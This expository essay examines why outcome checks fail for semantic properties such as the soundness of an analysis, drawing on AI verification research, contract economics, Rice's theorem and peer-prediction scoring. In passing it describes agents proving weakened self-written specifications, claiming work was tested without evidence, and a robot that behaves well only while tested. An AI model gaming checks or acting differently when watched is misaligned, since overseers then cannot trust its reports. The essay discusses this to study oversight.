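# Limits of outcome-based verification for semantic properties such as the quality of an analysis

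## What an outcome check needs, shown on a server stop signal and an analysis

Outcome-based verification means judging a piece of work by a result in the world, rather than by how the work reads or what its producer, whether a person or an AI system, says about it. It works well for an instruction such as "stop when the server is overloaded", because obeying it leaves traces that anyone can inspect. It is poorly suited to "write a good analysis", because no separate event occurs when an analysis is good, and the existence of the text doesn't show whether it is sound.

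Soundness, relevance and insight are semantic properties, which means they depend on what a text means and how well it serves its purpose. People mostly assess them by reading, and a person or model that rates work this way is called a judge. This matters for AI because developers train and supervise their systems with whatever checks they have. They can check mathematics by comparing an answer with a known one, and code by running the program. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a paper on training models towards expert writing, notes that open-ended writing has no such check and that models optimised without one tend to produce fluent but low-quality text.

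Machine-learning papers use the word "outcome" in several ways. In *OPV* (2025), on checking long chains of model reasoning, an outcome-based verifier checks only whether the final answer matches an independently known correct answer. *VeriGraph* (2026), on data-analysis agents, uses "outcome verifier" for two different procedures. If a reference answer exists, a model compares the agent's findings with it. Otherwise, a model scores relevance, analytical depth and logical soundness, which makes it a judge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines its outcome label by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, which can also depend on opinion.

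*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) divides tasks into verifiable ones, which have a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable ones, which have subjective criteria such as aesthetics or creativity. An analysis fits neither category well. For example, whether a price rise drove customers away is a factual question, but nobody has recorded the answer.

### The stop signal

In an invented example, a monitoring program sends a batch job a stop signal when server load exceeds 80% for one minute, and the job must then end within 30 seconds. Both kinds of rule are common. *Alerting rules*, part of the documentation for the monitoring system Prometheus, describes a clause that delays an alert until its condition has held for a set time. Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices* explains that Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, sends a program a stop signal, waits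 30 seconds by default and then kills it.

Suppose a stop signal goes out after the load record shows 91% throughout the preceding minute, and the rule sets the limit at 80%. Comparing the record with the rule confirms that the signal followed the rule. The load record alone is not enough to judge whether 80% was a sensible limit, because that is a question about the system's design.

The same method works for decisions that look more like judgement calls. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied when a coding agent should give up and ask for help. They took solvable repair tasks, introduced one of twelve blockers into the working environment, and wrote a card for each blocker specifying what evidence would be sufficient for stopping. A rule-based program then compared each run's record with the card and marked the step at which the agent had seen sufficient evidence.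 By step 5 of one run, the agent had tried an edit that was refused, learned that the administrator account owned the folder, and failed to change the permissions. It continued until it had used all 80 steps. On blockers that required outside help, 98.6% of runs gathered sufficient evidence, and 33.5% exhausted their budget anyway. No judge had to assess each run, because the researchers had already defined sufficient evidence in the cards. They used tests to check separately whether patches were correct.

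Twelve seconds after the stop signal, well within the limit, the job is no longer in the operating system's process list. This suggests that the signal stopped it, though there is a small chance that the job happened to finish its work at that moment. A log showing half its items unprocessed would rule that out.

After the stop signal, load falls to 55%. This reading is as reliable as the earlier reading of 91%, but a single episode can't show whether stopping helped, because load might have fallen anyway, for example if another program finished or users went home. An operator could find out by withholding the signal at random in half of the next hundred overloads and comparing the two groups.

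*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into a live cloud system and asks an AI agent first for a written diagnosis and then for a repair. Programs check the repair on the system itself, for instance by measuring the share of user requests that succeed. A model judge, given a description of the true fault, answers nine yes/no questions about the diagnosis. Repairs succeeded 68–89% of the time when the diagnosis was right, depending on the agent and on whether the researchers added distracting noise, and 22–62% of the time when it was wrong. Agents could repair a fault they had misdiagnosed because they applied a familiar fix to a familiar symptom or kept trying until something worked. A recovered server is therefore evidence that the agent understood the fault, but often weak evidence.

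Clark and colleagues had planted the fault in that experiment, so they knew the answer. This gave the judge an advantage that judges of analyses usually lack. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the judge's verdicts matched a human expert's 95% of the time.

### Five requirements

The stop signal is easy to check because its result is observable, recorded independently of the producer, judged by a criterion fixed beforehand, attributable to the signal, and available in time to act. Whether stopping helped is hard to check because the outcome can't be attributed to the stop.

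An independently observable result is an event or state that a third party can record without relying on the producer or on a judgement of quality. Research on software states this requirement most plainly. Böhme (2019), in *MCPA*, proposed estimating how often a program has some property by watching many runs of it. Let $\mu$ be the true probability that the property holds and $\hat{\mu}$ the share of observed runs in which it held. The method guarantees that

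$$P(|\hat{\mu}-\mu| \ge \epsilon) \le \delta,$$

so that the estimate misses by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $\delta$, and more runs allow a smaller $\epsilon$. With the 86.4 billion requests that Netflix handled each day in 2018, the bound becomes extremely tight. If none of those requests exposed a security flaw, the chance of one doing so is below $5.3 \cdot 10^{-11}$, with 99% confidence.

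All of this rests on the explicit assumption that software can automatically observe, on each run, whether the property held. Response time, energy use and memory errors meet this assumption. Böhme also allows "correct behavior" as a property, but only under the same assumption, and software testers often have no way to recognise correct behaviour (the test-oracle problem). The assumption therefore limits what outcome checks can cover. A firm could collect a million memos and still be unable to estimate the share that are sound, because $\hat{\mu}$ needs a yes or no for each memo and no instrument supplies one.

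An outcome check needs to be independent of the producer, so the operator confirms that a job has stopped from the load record and the process list, not from a line in the job's own output reading "stopped". *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) uses this independence to define hard evidence as evidence that a procedure can verify against an external reference without access to the agent's internal state, such as a repeated test run or a comparison of database snapshots. It classes an agent's written reasoning as soft evidence, since accepting it means trusting the agent's report on itself.

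The 80% limit existed before the signal went out, so nobody could choose it to fit the result. Even formal proof needs this sort of precaution. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when an agent writes its own specification, a successful proof needs separate evidence that the specification captures the task. An agent can restrict the permitted inputs to an easy case and prove something true that doesn't show it completed the task.

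Attribution means establishing that a result came from the work and not from chance or another cause. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for checkers of mathematical and engineering reasoning, targets "lucky guesses", where a faulty derivation ends in the right answer. The same problem arises in health care. According to *Definition of a core set of quality indicators*, a review of HIV care, an outcome is a valid measure of quality only if it is closely related to processes of care that staff can change.

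The result must also come soon enough, which for a server can mean twelve seconds. *Immediate Outcome Indicators in Perioperative Care*, a study of Tanzanian hospitals, describes final measures such as death rates as long-term figures that take time to calculate and also reflect influences outside the hospital. The next team can still learn from a late result, but it arrives too late to prevent a mistake in the current decision.

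### The memo about lost customers

In another invented example, a subscription firm raises its price on 1 April, and the head of sales later asks an analyst, human or AI, why customers are leaving. The analyst writes that the firm lost 8% of its customers in the second quarter because of the price rise, cites an exit survey in which 41% of respondents named price as their reason, and predicts that losses will return to normal if the firm reverses the rise. The analyst leaves out that the firm also changed its payment provider in April and that the new provider rejected many stored cards.

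An outcome check works for the 8% figure. Anyone with access to the billing records can count 50,000 customers at the end of March and 46,000 of them still paying at the end of June. The records exist independently of the analyst, the count takes minutes, and attribution is barely an issue because the figure involves no claim about causes. Only the criterion for counting a customer as lost needs care. Suppose the 8% includes customers who paused their accounts, and excluding them gives 6%. If the analyst chooses the definition after seeing both numbers, the figure is slanted even though others can reproduce it.

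A third party can check that the survey exists and that 41% appears in it. It is harder to check whether the survey supports the conclusion, because people who answer exit surveys may differ from those who don't, and a customer whose card failed may never have received one. *Sapien* (2026), a system for restricting what AI agents may do, makes the same distinction using a small task in which an agent summarises a file of notes and emails the summary to Alice. Ordinary code can enforce which file the agent reads and who receives the email. Checking whether the email faithfully summarises the notes requires semantic judgement, so the system asks a language model a narrow yes/no question. That question is still easier than whether the survey supports the conclusion, because the model has both texts and only needs to compare them.

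The causal claim fails on attribution because nobody can observe how many customers would have left at the old price. The firm raised its price once, for everyone, whereas the server's operator could withhold the signal at random. If the firm had raised the price for a randomly chosen half of its customers, it could have compared losses between the halves, and the claim that the rise caused losses would have been about as checkable as the server's load. The difficulty therefore comes as much from how the firm introduced the price as from the kind of claim.

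The prediction looks most like the server rule, but it lacks a criterion because the analyst gave no date and no number for "normal". With both added ("below 3% a quarter by 31 December"), a third party could settle it. Even then, if the firm keeps the new price, the prediction is never tested. If the firm reverses the rise, the result arrives after the decision the memo was supposed to inform. And if the payment provider repairs its fault in the meantime, losses will fall and the prediction will come true for a reason the analyst never considered.

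That missing explanation is the strangest part of the memo to check. Once somebody suggests it, an analyst can use the payment logs to count, in an afternoon, how many of the 4,000 lost customers had a rejected card. That count is observable, independent of the memo's analyst and quick to get, but nothing prompts anyone to look for it. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI customer-service agents in regulated businesses, shows a more manageable kind of omission. In a banking task, its outcome checker inspects whether the agent filed the right dispute over the right transaction, but cannot detect whether the agent gave the customer the required disclosures. A separate process grader can check the disclosures because the requirements exist before the conversation starts. Nobody can give a checker the full list of explanations that the memo should consider, because writing that list would require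 doing a large part of the analysis.

Usefulness to the reader is the hardest of these properties to check by outcome. The head of sales may report that the memo helped her, but that is a reader's rating, not an outcome. If she reverses the price rise, one could count that observable act as a sign of usefulness. But it would be a poor proxy (a measurable quantity standing in for the property one cares about), because a persuasive memo with the wrong explanation can lead to the same act. Next year's profit is also observable, but it comes late and has too many other causes.

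### Accepting evidence without claiming correctness

A firm could still insist on the parts that pass. Coding agents already work under similar rules. *Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's statement that its work is "tested" or "reviewed" as a claim, and lets the work advance only when a gate accepts fresh, machine-verifiable evidence tied to the current state of the code. "Proof" here means evidence that the gate admits under a stated trust model, and the paper says explicitly that it does not mean the program is semantically correct.

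Within that limit the gate seems to help. Huang and colleagues counted deliverables that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. A simple loop without the gate produced 31 of these in 1,800 runs, and the gated version produced 2. A comparison version that used nearly the same amount of computation, and had a reviewer but no enforcement, produced 14. The evidence comes from one model family and 24 tasks. On the Proof-or-Stop project page, the team reports that independent review turned up 93% of one set of findings from its own development work while the author's own tests were passing. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the reviewer's reading, and the gate can't judge the quality of that reading even though it can require a review.

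Evidence about procedure can also fail to show whether a result is correct. In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter control system of the same general type on 19 scored repair runs. Seven of the patches passed a blind test of correctness, but none of the 19 runs completed the system's own procedure. They call the experiment exploratory because they cut it from 140 planned runs to 60 across all conditions after seeing interim results. In doing so, they hold their own work to the requirement that a criterion be fixed beforehand.

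A gate for memos could require that the 8% be reproducible from the billing records, that the survey contain the quoted number, and that a second analyst sign off. The memo about the price rise could meet all three requirements and still give the wrong explanation. Huang and colleagues could count the wrong deliverables that passed their gate because they had hidden tests to run, but nobody has such tests for the memo.

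## Why a check fails without a result that others can observe

Even with no hidden tests, checking the memo about lost customers could take much less work than writing it. Many people who can't solve a hard sudoku can confirm a finished one in a minute, and some of the optimism about supervising AI rests on the hope that other work is also easier to check than to do. Arguments against that hope come from AI research, software testing, the economics of contracts and the theory of computation. Most of them show that checking takes a lot of work, or that rewarding the checkable parts of a job distorts the rest, but not that checking the quality of an analysis is impossible.

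### Checking and doing

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the standard example of someone who multiplies two 1000-digit primes and asks someone else to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed pair takes a split second. Computer scientists describe such cases with the class NP, which contains the yes/no questions where every "yes" has a short certificate, or evidence that a computer can check quickly. If the question is whether a large number has a factor below some limit, the certificate is such a factor.

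The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that how much harder a task is to solve than to check varies a lot. Engineers need years to build a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Hypotheses about diet are even harder to check. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this benefits a general population would take years.

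Wei's "verifier's law" states that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The table applies his five conditions for verifiability to the memo, which attributed the loss of 8% of a firm's customers to a price rise and left out a new payment provider that was rejecting stored cards.

| Wei's condition | The 8% figure | The claim that the price rise caused the losses | The memo as a whole |
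|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes, once the firm defines a lost customer | No | No, readers differ over what matters |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes, once someone has written the database query | No, a randomised price test takes months | No, a careful reading takes hours |
| A checker can handle many answers at once | Yes | Only if a price test has already supplied the answer | Only with many readers |
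| The check closely tracks quality | Yes | Poorly, since losses can fall for other reasons | Unknown |
| Answers are easy to rank | Yes, by the size of the error | Partly, if each memo forecasts a number | Only by readers' preferences |

The "unknown" entry is the most awkward because measuring how closely a check tracks quality requires a separate measure of quality to compare it with. No such measure is available for a whole memo.

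As evidence for his law, Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far and that most of them are easy to verify. He also says that a benchmark failing any of the first four conditions would be hard to popularize. This selection weakens the evidence, because results drawn almost entirely from checkable tasks don't show how well AI does on other tasks. The law also doesn't imply that training is impossible without an outcome check, and developers do train models against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a judge scores.

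Wei observes that people can make checking easier by doing some work in advance. A competition problem becomes trivial to check once somebody has written an answer key, and a coding problem becomes quick to check once it has good test cases. For the memo, a randomised price test would serve as the answer key. The test would be expensive, but it could settle the causal claim in every memo about that price rise.

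Kim argues in *Rethinking Verifiability* that checking a competition answer without the answer key is almost as hard as solving the problem, because a bare final number reveals little about how the solver reached it. Kim calls the key privileged information because checkers don't know how to produce it from the problem and the proposed answer. A critique, which they do know how to produce from these, is auxiliary information. It can save a checker a lot of work, but it contains no new facts about whether the answer is right.

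Kim assumes that the problem and the answer together determine correctness. This is true in mathematics but not for the memo, because whether the price drove customers away depends on facts about customers that appear in neither the question nor the memo. A critic who reads only the memo may find an error in its reasoning, but would need outside evidence, such as the payment logs, to discover the rejected cards.

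### Christiano and Wentworth

Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, who both research AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), disagree sharply about how much real work is easy to check. The question matters to them because people might delegate alignment research to AI systems, and would then need to recognise bad research.

Christiano holds that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field. It is easier to recognise a good computer-science paper than to write one, and easier to test a graphics chip than to build one. He thinks the same is true of philosophy and futurism, though he grants that the evidence there is less objective. His examples depend on conditions that the memo's readers mostly lack. To verify software, he wants to interact with it, hear a clear explanation and see good tests. He says that judging a machine-learning paper takes more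 data than the paper usually contains, and that independent replications could provide it.

Wentworth thinks the intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one comes from problems in NP, where easy checking is part of the definition. His counterexample is a shopper who wants the fridge that is best according to their own long-term values. Making this an NP problem would require a test that a fridge passes if and only if it is the best. Wentworth says he couldn't write one even if it could include a quantum-level simulation of himself, because neither his stated values nor his choices match his long-term values. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that a particular fridge was best, he still couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions described his values correctly.

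One objection is that the fridge example has little to do with NP. Counting all the solutions of a large logical formula is probably outside NP too, but anyone can describe a slow way to do it, by trying every combination and counting the successes. Nobody can describe any method, fast or slow, for choosing the fridge. If the shopper could write down a formula that scored fridges by the shopper's values, a computer could easily score every fridge and pick the best. The fridge problem lacks a specification, and more computing power won't supply one. This objection seems right, but it makes Wentworth's point more precise rather than refuting it, because "write a good analysis" also lacks a specification.

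A stronger reply is that Wentworth answers a claim Christiano didn't make. Christiano's slogan is that checking is easier than doing, but Wentworth attributes to him the broader view that checking is generally easy. People who could never build a chair can still tell whether one is comfortable by sitting in it, and they benefit from buying it. Wentworth responds that the properties people can easily check seldom include all the ones that matter. He describes desks and screens that hold his neck at an awkward angle, which he notices only when his neck hurts hours later. He suspects that most of his household goods have similar flaws, and thinks this could be tested, but only at great cost. Both sides rely mainly on anecdotes.

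Both could be right about the memo. Suppose it takes 40 hours to write and 25 to check properly. Checking is then easier than writing, as Christiano says, but the head of sales still won't spend 25 hours on it.

The dispute also produced a distinction that is useful for analyses. Establishing that a program has no security hole is extremely hard, but confirming a hole that somebody has pointed out is usually quite easy. Similarly, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw, which others could then confirm. The memo's claim that "many of the lost customers had rejected cards" has something close to a certificate, because the payment logs contain the count, but there is no such record for the claim that "no other explanation fits".

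Christiano's side concludes that AI critics can do much of the work of overseeing other AI systems, since people only need to confirm the flaws the critics find. This is a good reason to use critics, but fixing the flaws they find doesn't show that none remain. A lack of known counterexamples is also weak evidence if people tend to miss them.

For most analyses, the argument about checking and doing therefore shows that checking takes work, not that it is impossible. When the person asking can't say what a good answer would be, the check lacks a specification, and talking with them about what they need may supply part of it.

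### Programs whose right output nobody knows

Software testing has a related problem. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker observed that theories of testing assumed that testers had an oracle, meaning a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if one exists in theory but is too difficult to use in practice. Some programs are non-testable because people wrote them to find an answer that nobody had. Others produce too much output for anyone to inspect it all.

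Suppose an engineer's program calculates that a new engine part will reach 412 degrees. If the engineer had already known that the right answer was 407, he wouldn't have needed the program. A head of sales who asks for an analysis of why customers are leaving is in the same position, because she doesn't already know the reason.

Programs called "non-testable" can still be partly tested. Weyuker noted that testers can often recognise a wrong output without knowing the right one. For example, a temperature below absolute zero is wrong, and so is a memo that says a firm lost 120% of its customers. Testers can also have a second team write the program independently from the same description, and compare the outputs. A disagreement shows that at least one output is wrong, but matching outputs may share a mistake, for example because both teams misread the description. Later researchers added metamorphic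 testing, which checks whether the output changes as it should when the input changes.

These methods catch errors but do not confirm that an output is right. They help find arithmetic mistakes and impossible claims, but the memo's main fault was that it gave a plausible explanation and left out a better one. A second analyst with the same exit survey could easily leave out the same explanation.

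The test-oracle problem makes a check impossible only relative to what people know at the time. The engineer can later build the part and measure it, and the firm can run a price experiment. Both oracles cost money, and their results may arrive after the decision.

### Services that the buyer can't assess afterwards

Economists who study contracts call performance verifiable only if the parties can prove it to a disinterested third party, such as a court, as well as observe it themselves. An independently observable result is verifiable in this sense. The head of sales and the analyst may both know that the memo was careless, but a contract that pays a bonus for "careful work" is hard to enforce if neither of them can prove whether the work was careful.

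Sometimes even buyers can't observe the quality of what they bought. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for such purchases in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. The term extended the economist Phillip Nelson's earlier classification, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter summarise in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Buyers can inspect a search good, such as clothing, before they pay. They learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. Even consuming a credence good doesn't reveal its quality.

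Car repair is the usual example. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work just as well if the old ones were fine, so a car that stops properly doesn't show that the repair was necessary. Likewise, a patient can recover after losing a healthy appendix, so recovery doesn't show that the operation was necessary. A bad outcome can also be misleading. A wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may still start to hurt, so a toothache doesn't prove that the dentist neglected anything.

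Much of the memo is a credence good. If losses fall after the firm reverses the price rise, the payment provider's repair may still be the reason. If losses stay high, the analyst may still have been right about the second quarter, because a new competitor could have arrived since. Either way, the head of sales doesn't learn what she needs to decide whether to hire the analyst again.

This creates room for fraud as well as honest error. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes customers who still worry, after paying the bill, that the service was never provided or that the treatment was unnecessary. An analyst could similarly bill for searching for rival explanations without having done so.

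The obstacle is a lack of information. A customer who asks to keep the old brake shoes can show them to another mechanic, and a surgeon can send the appendix to a laboratory. Both steps preserve evidence that would otherwise disappear. A firm could likewise require analysts to keep their queries, their discarded explanations and the data they looked at. A second analyst would still have to interpret that material, so the firm wouldn't get an easy outcome check, but it would have something to inspect. The theory of credence goods suggests that checking takes effort and that sellers have an incentive to exploit buyers who don't make that effort.

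### Paying only for the checkable part

A firm might reward whatever it can verify and hope that the rest is done well. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyses when this backfires. One of its examples is the controversy over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills that the tests covered.

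In the model, a worker spends $t_1$ hours on a measured task and $t_2$ hours on an unmeasured one, at a personal cost of $C(t_1,t_2)$. The employer pays a fixed amount plus $\alpha_1$ for each hour's worth of measured output. The employer would like to pay $\alpha_2$ for the other task but can't measure it, so $\alpha_2=0$. The worker adds hours to each task until the last hour costs as much as it earns.

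The simple case is the one where the tasks are perfect substitutes, meaning that an hour costs the worker the same wherever it goes. The cost then depends only on the total, $C(t_1+t_2)$, and a worker who does some of both must satisfy

$$\alpha_1 = C'(t_1+t_2) = \alpha_2.$$

Since $\alpha_2$ is zero, $\alpha_1$ must be zero too, because any positive reward for the measured task makes the worker abandon the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, a fixed wage is the best linear contract, even for a worker who doesn't mind financial risk.

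This result depends on the assumption, missing from many earlier models, that people will do some work without extra pay. If the analyst did nothing on a fixed wage, removing the bonus wouldn't improve the memo.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. An analyst on a fixed wage is content to work 10 hours, and working $T$ hours instead costs the analyst personally $2(T-10)^2$ dollars. The analyst divides the hours between checking citations, at four an hour, and inference, or working out what the evidence supports. With $c$ hours of checking and $i$ hours of inference, the memo is worth $100\sqrt{c \cdot i}$ dollars to the firm. On a fixed wage the analyst doesn't mind how the hours are split, so the firm asks for five of each and gets a memo worth \$500.

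The firm then offers \$5 for every citation that a second person confirms as accurate. An hour of checking now earns \$20, while an hour of inference earns nothing. The analyst spends 15 hours on citations and none on inference, stopping when another hour would cost more than \$20. The firm pays a \$300 bonus for 60 accurate citations, but the memo is worth nothing. A bonus of one cent per citation would also eliminate inference, although the analyst would work only slightly more than 10 hours.

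Real analysts aren't this extreme. Most would find the fifteenth hour of citation-checking more tedious than the first hour of thinking, and many care whether the memo is right. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cover this case. For a worker indifferent to risk, the best reward for the measured task is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of one more hour on each task, $C_{12}$ measures how much an hour on one task raises the cost of an hour on the other, and $C_{22}$ measures how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more tiresome. The second term is the price of distraction.

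Suppose the analyst's personal cost is instead $(c-5)^2+(i-5)^2+(c-5)(i-5)$, so that each task becomes tiresome on its own and the two still compete. Without a bonus, the analyst again spends five hours on each. With a bonus of 75 cents per citation, or \$3 an hour, the analyst spends seven hours on checking and four on inference, and the memo's value rises to about \$529. At \$3 per citation, the analyst spends 13 hours on checking and one on inference, and the value falls to about \$361. A modest reward for checked citations can therefore help, but in this example the firm would have to know the memo's value to find the right amount.

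If reading a source closely enough to confirm a citation makes the inference easier, then $C_{12}$ is negative and the case for rewarding citations is stronger. This is plausible for an analyst who reads the whole source, but less so for one who searches it for a matching sentence.

Some evidence from business fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of the electronics industry in which the perceived difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff. They also compare fast-food franchisees, who keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, with managers of company-owned restaurants, who typically get no explicit incentive. Under the theory, managers get none because an incentive could lead them to neglect the long-term value of the business. These patterns don't show that the theory's mechanism is the cause, however.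 For example, home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, but Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this may be because clients often change the design, which makes a deadline clause useless.

A possible remedy, based on the model, is to separate the jobs. An assistant could be paid for each citation checked while the analyst does the inference on a salary, so the analyst no longer has a bonus for spending time on citations instead of inference. This doesn't require anyone to measure the quality of the inference, but the firm still won't know how good it is.

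This argument about incentives assumes, without showing, that people can't check inference, and works out what follows. It applies to AI systems mainly by analogy. A model trained on a citation score doesn't get tired, but it may have to divide a limited answer length or amount of computation between citations and reasoning.

### Rice's theorem and the word "semantic"

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is the one true impossibility result in this area, but its use of the word "semantic" is misleading. In the theorem, a property of a computer program is semantic if it depends only on the program's input-output behaviour, so two programs that always give the same results either both have it or both lack it. For example, returning 7 for every input is a semantic property, but having fewer than 100 lines is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs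 have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the program has it.

The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm answers this for all programs. Suppose an algorithm could always recognise programs that return 7 for every input. To find out whether some program $q$ finishes, one could write a new program that runs $q$ and then returns 7. The new program returns 7 for every input exactly when $q$ finishes, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for other non-trivial semantic properties, with a small change if a program that never finishes also has the property.

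Rice's theorem is about the input-output behavior of programs, so it doesn't apply to a memo, whose soundness depends on what its sentences mean and on how the world is. The quality of a memo is decidable in the theorem's technical sense. There are finitely many possible memos of under 10,000 characters. If each one either is or isn't a sound answer to a fixed question, then a program exists that stores the correct verdict for every memo and looks it up. Nobody knows which verdicts to store, so the obstacle is again missing knowledge, not undecidability.

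Even for software, the theorem only rules out a single algorithm that is right about all programs. Many individual programs are easy to check. For example, a program without loops or recursion will clearly finish. A client can also refuse any program that is too convoluted to check and ask for a simpler one, though this means rejecting some correct programs.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, extend the result to machines that act in the world. They describe a robot's behaviour as an endless stream of situations and responses, and they define a robot as having a property if every stream it can generate has that property. The properties they consider include obeying the law and acting ethically, which are much closer to the everyday meaning of "semantic". They prove that, under what they call mild conditions, no algorithm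 can always decide from a robot's program whether the robot has a given non-trivial property.

A driverless car illustrates the proof. The car stays parked while its computer runs some program $q$, and it starts breaking traffic rules if $q$ ever finishes. Assuming that a parked car breaks no rules, this car obeys them forever exactly when $q$ never finishes. An algorithm that could always tell lawful cars from unlawful ones would therefore solve the halting problem.

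Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's second theorem concerns a verifier that may read a robot's program, choose the situations the robot faces and watch it for a finite time before answering yes or no. To show that no such verifier is always right, they construct a robot that can see the verdict. The robot behaves well during the test, then misbehaves if the verdict is yes and continues to behave well if it is no, so the verdict is wrong either way. They conclude that general verification of ethical or legal behaviour is not feasible in their model, and recommend designing systems to be correct by construction.

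The conclusion depends heavily on requiring the verifier to give a definite and correct answer for every robot. Neither theorem applies to a verifier that may answer "unclear", though such a verifier might give that answer very often. The second theorem also requires that the robot have access to the verifier's progress, and that a verifier that answers "no" would do so whichever test it chose, which the paper calls a strong requirement.

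Judging an analysis faces a more basic limit. The theorems assume that each complete stream of behaviour either is or isn't ethical, and concern whether anyone can predict which streams a robot will produce. The memo is already complete, and the hard part is deciding whether it is any good. Unlike the robot's behaviour, a finished memo can't change in response to the verdict. An AI system that writes memos might change what it writes next, so the theorems have some bearing on a guarantee about all of its future work.

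## What agreement between judges can and cannot replace

A firm that has no record of whether its memos are sound could have two people read each memo and compare their verdicts. Economists and computer scientists have built several scoring schemes on this idea, some with mathematical guarantees. These schemes can give judges a reason to report honestly, but honest judges can still agree on a wrong verdict.

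### Scoring a judge by another judge's report

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes the peer-prediction method for cases where nobody can compare a report with an independent, objective outcome. It gives several reasons why such an outcome may be unavailable. A product's "quality" may have no objective outcome. The owner may be the only person who knows how often a product breaks down. An admissions committee member who can veto a candidate can make the outcome match her own rating. Or the outcome may arrive too late to motivate anyone.

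Simply paying people when their reports match can give them a reason to misreport. In an example from the paper, half of all products are of the better type, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of the better products and 45% of the others. A buyer who has had a bad experience should still expect the next buyer to have a good one, with probability 0.54. If the first buyer is paid only for matching the next buyer's report, they will report a good experience.

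Peer prediction pays for information instead. A central office takes one buyer's report, works out how likely it makes each possible report from another buyer, and pays the first buyer the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the other buyer actually reported. A report of "bad" leads the office to predict "good" with probability 0.54, and a report of "good" raises this to 0.71. For the buyer with the bad experience, the expected score from honesty is

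$$0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 = -0.69,$$

and the expected score from reporting "good" is

$$0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 = -0.75.$$

Honest reports therefore earn slightly more. Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by changing their own report while everyone else stays honest. The proof assumes the office and the buyers share beliefs about how common each type is and how each type produces good and bad experiences.

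Honesty isn't the only equilibrium, though. With the same numbers, suppose that every other buyer always reports "good". A buyer then earns $\ln 0.71 = -0.34$ for reporting "good" and $\ln 0.54 = -0.62$ for reporting "bad", so nobody gains by switching to "bad". Everyone also earns more than the average of $-0.63$ under honesty. Researchers call this an uninformative equilibrium because the reports no longer depend on the product.

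*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a scoring method that does not require the scorer to know the probabilities. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method gives high scores to answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose everyone predicts that 20% of analysts will call a memo unsound, and 30% do. The answer "unsound" scores $\ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41$, while the more popular answer "sound" scores $\ln(0.70/0.80) = -0.13$. Another part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

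The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's opinions. An analyst who finds the memo unsound will think the group underestimates how many others share that view, and so will expect an honest answer to score well even if it is a minority view. The guarantee also requires respondents to start from the same beliefs and, strictly speaking, requires infinitely many respondents, though later versions work for small groups.

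In both schemes, "truthful" means that people report what they perceived or believe. This is enough for questions about tastes and opinions, where there is no further fact to get right. But an analyst who sincerely thinks that the price rise drove the customers away is truthful in this sense when he calls the memo sound, even if he is wrong. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. One-third of the items didn't exist, and the score heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise them. This was good evidence for the serum, but the researchers could get it only because they knew which items they had made up.

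### Agreeing about length

A more recent type of score removes the reward for always giving the same answer. In the version by Shnayder and colleagues, a judge earns the agreement on a shared item minus the agreement one would expect from the two judges' reports on unrelated items:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree on the same memo}) - \sum_s F_1(s)\,F_2(s).$$

Here $F_1(s)$ and $F_2(s)$ are the shares of each judge's other verdicts that equal $s$. Two judges who call every memo good always agree, but they would agree just as often if they judged unrelated memos, so they score zero.

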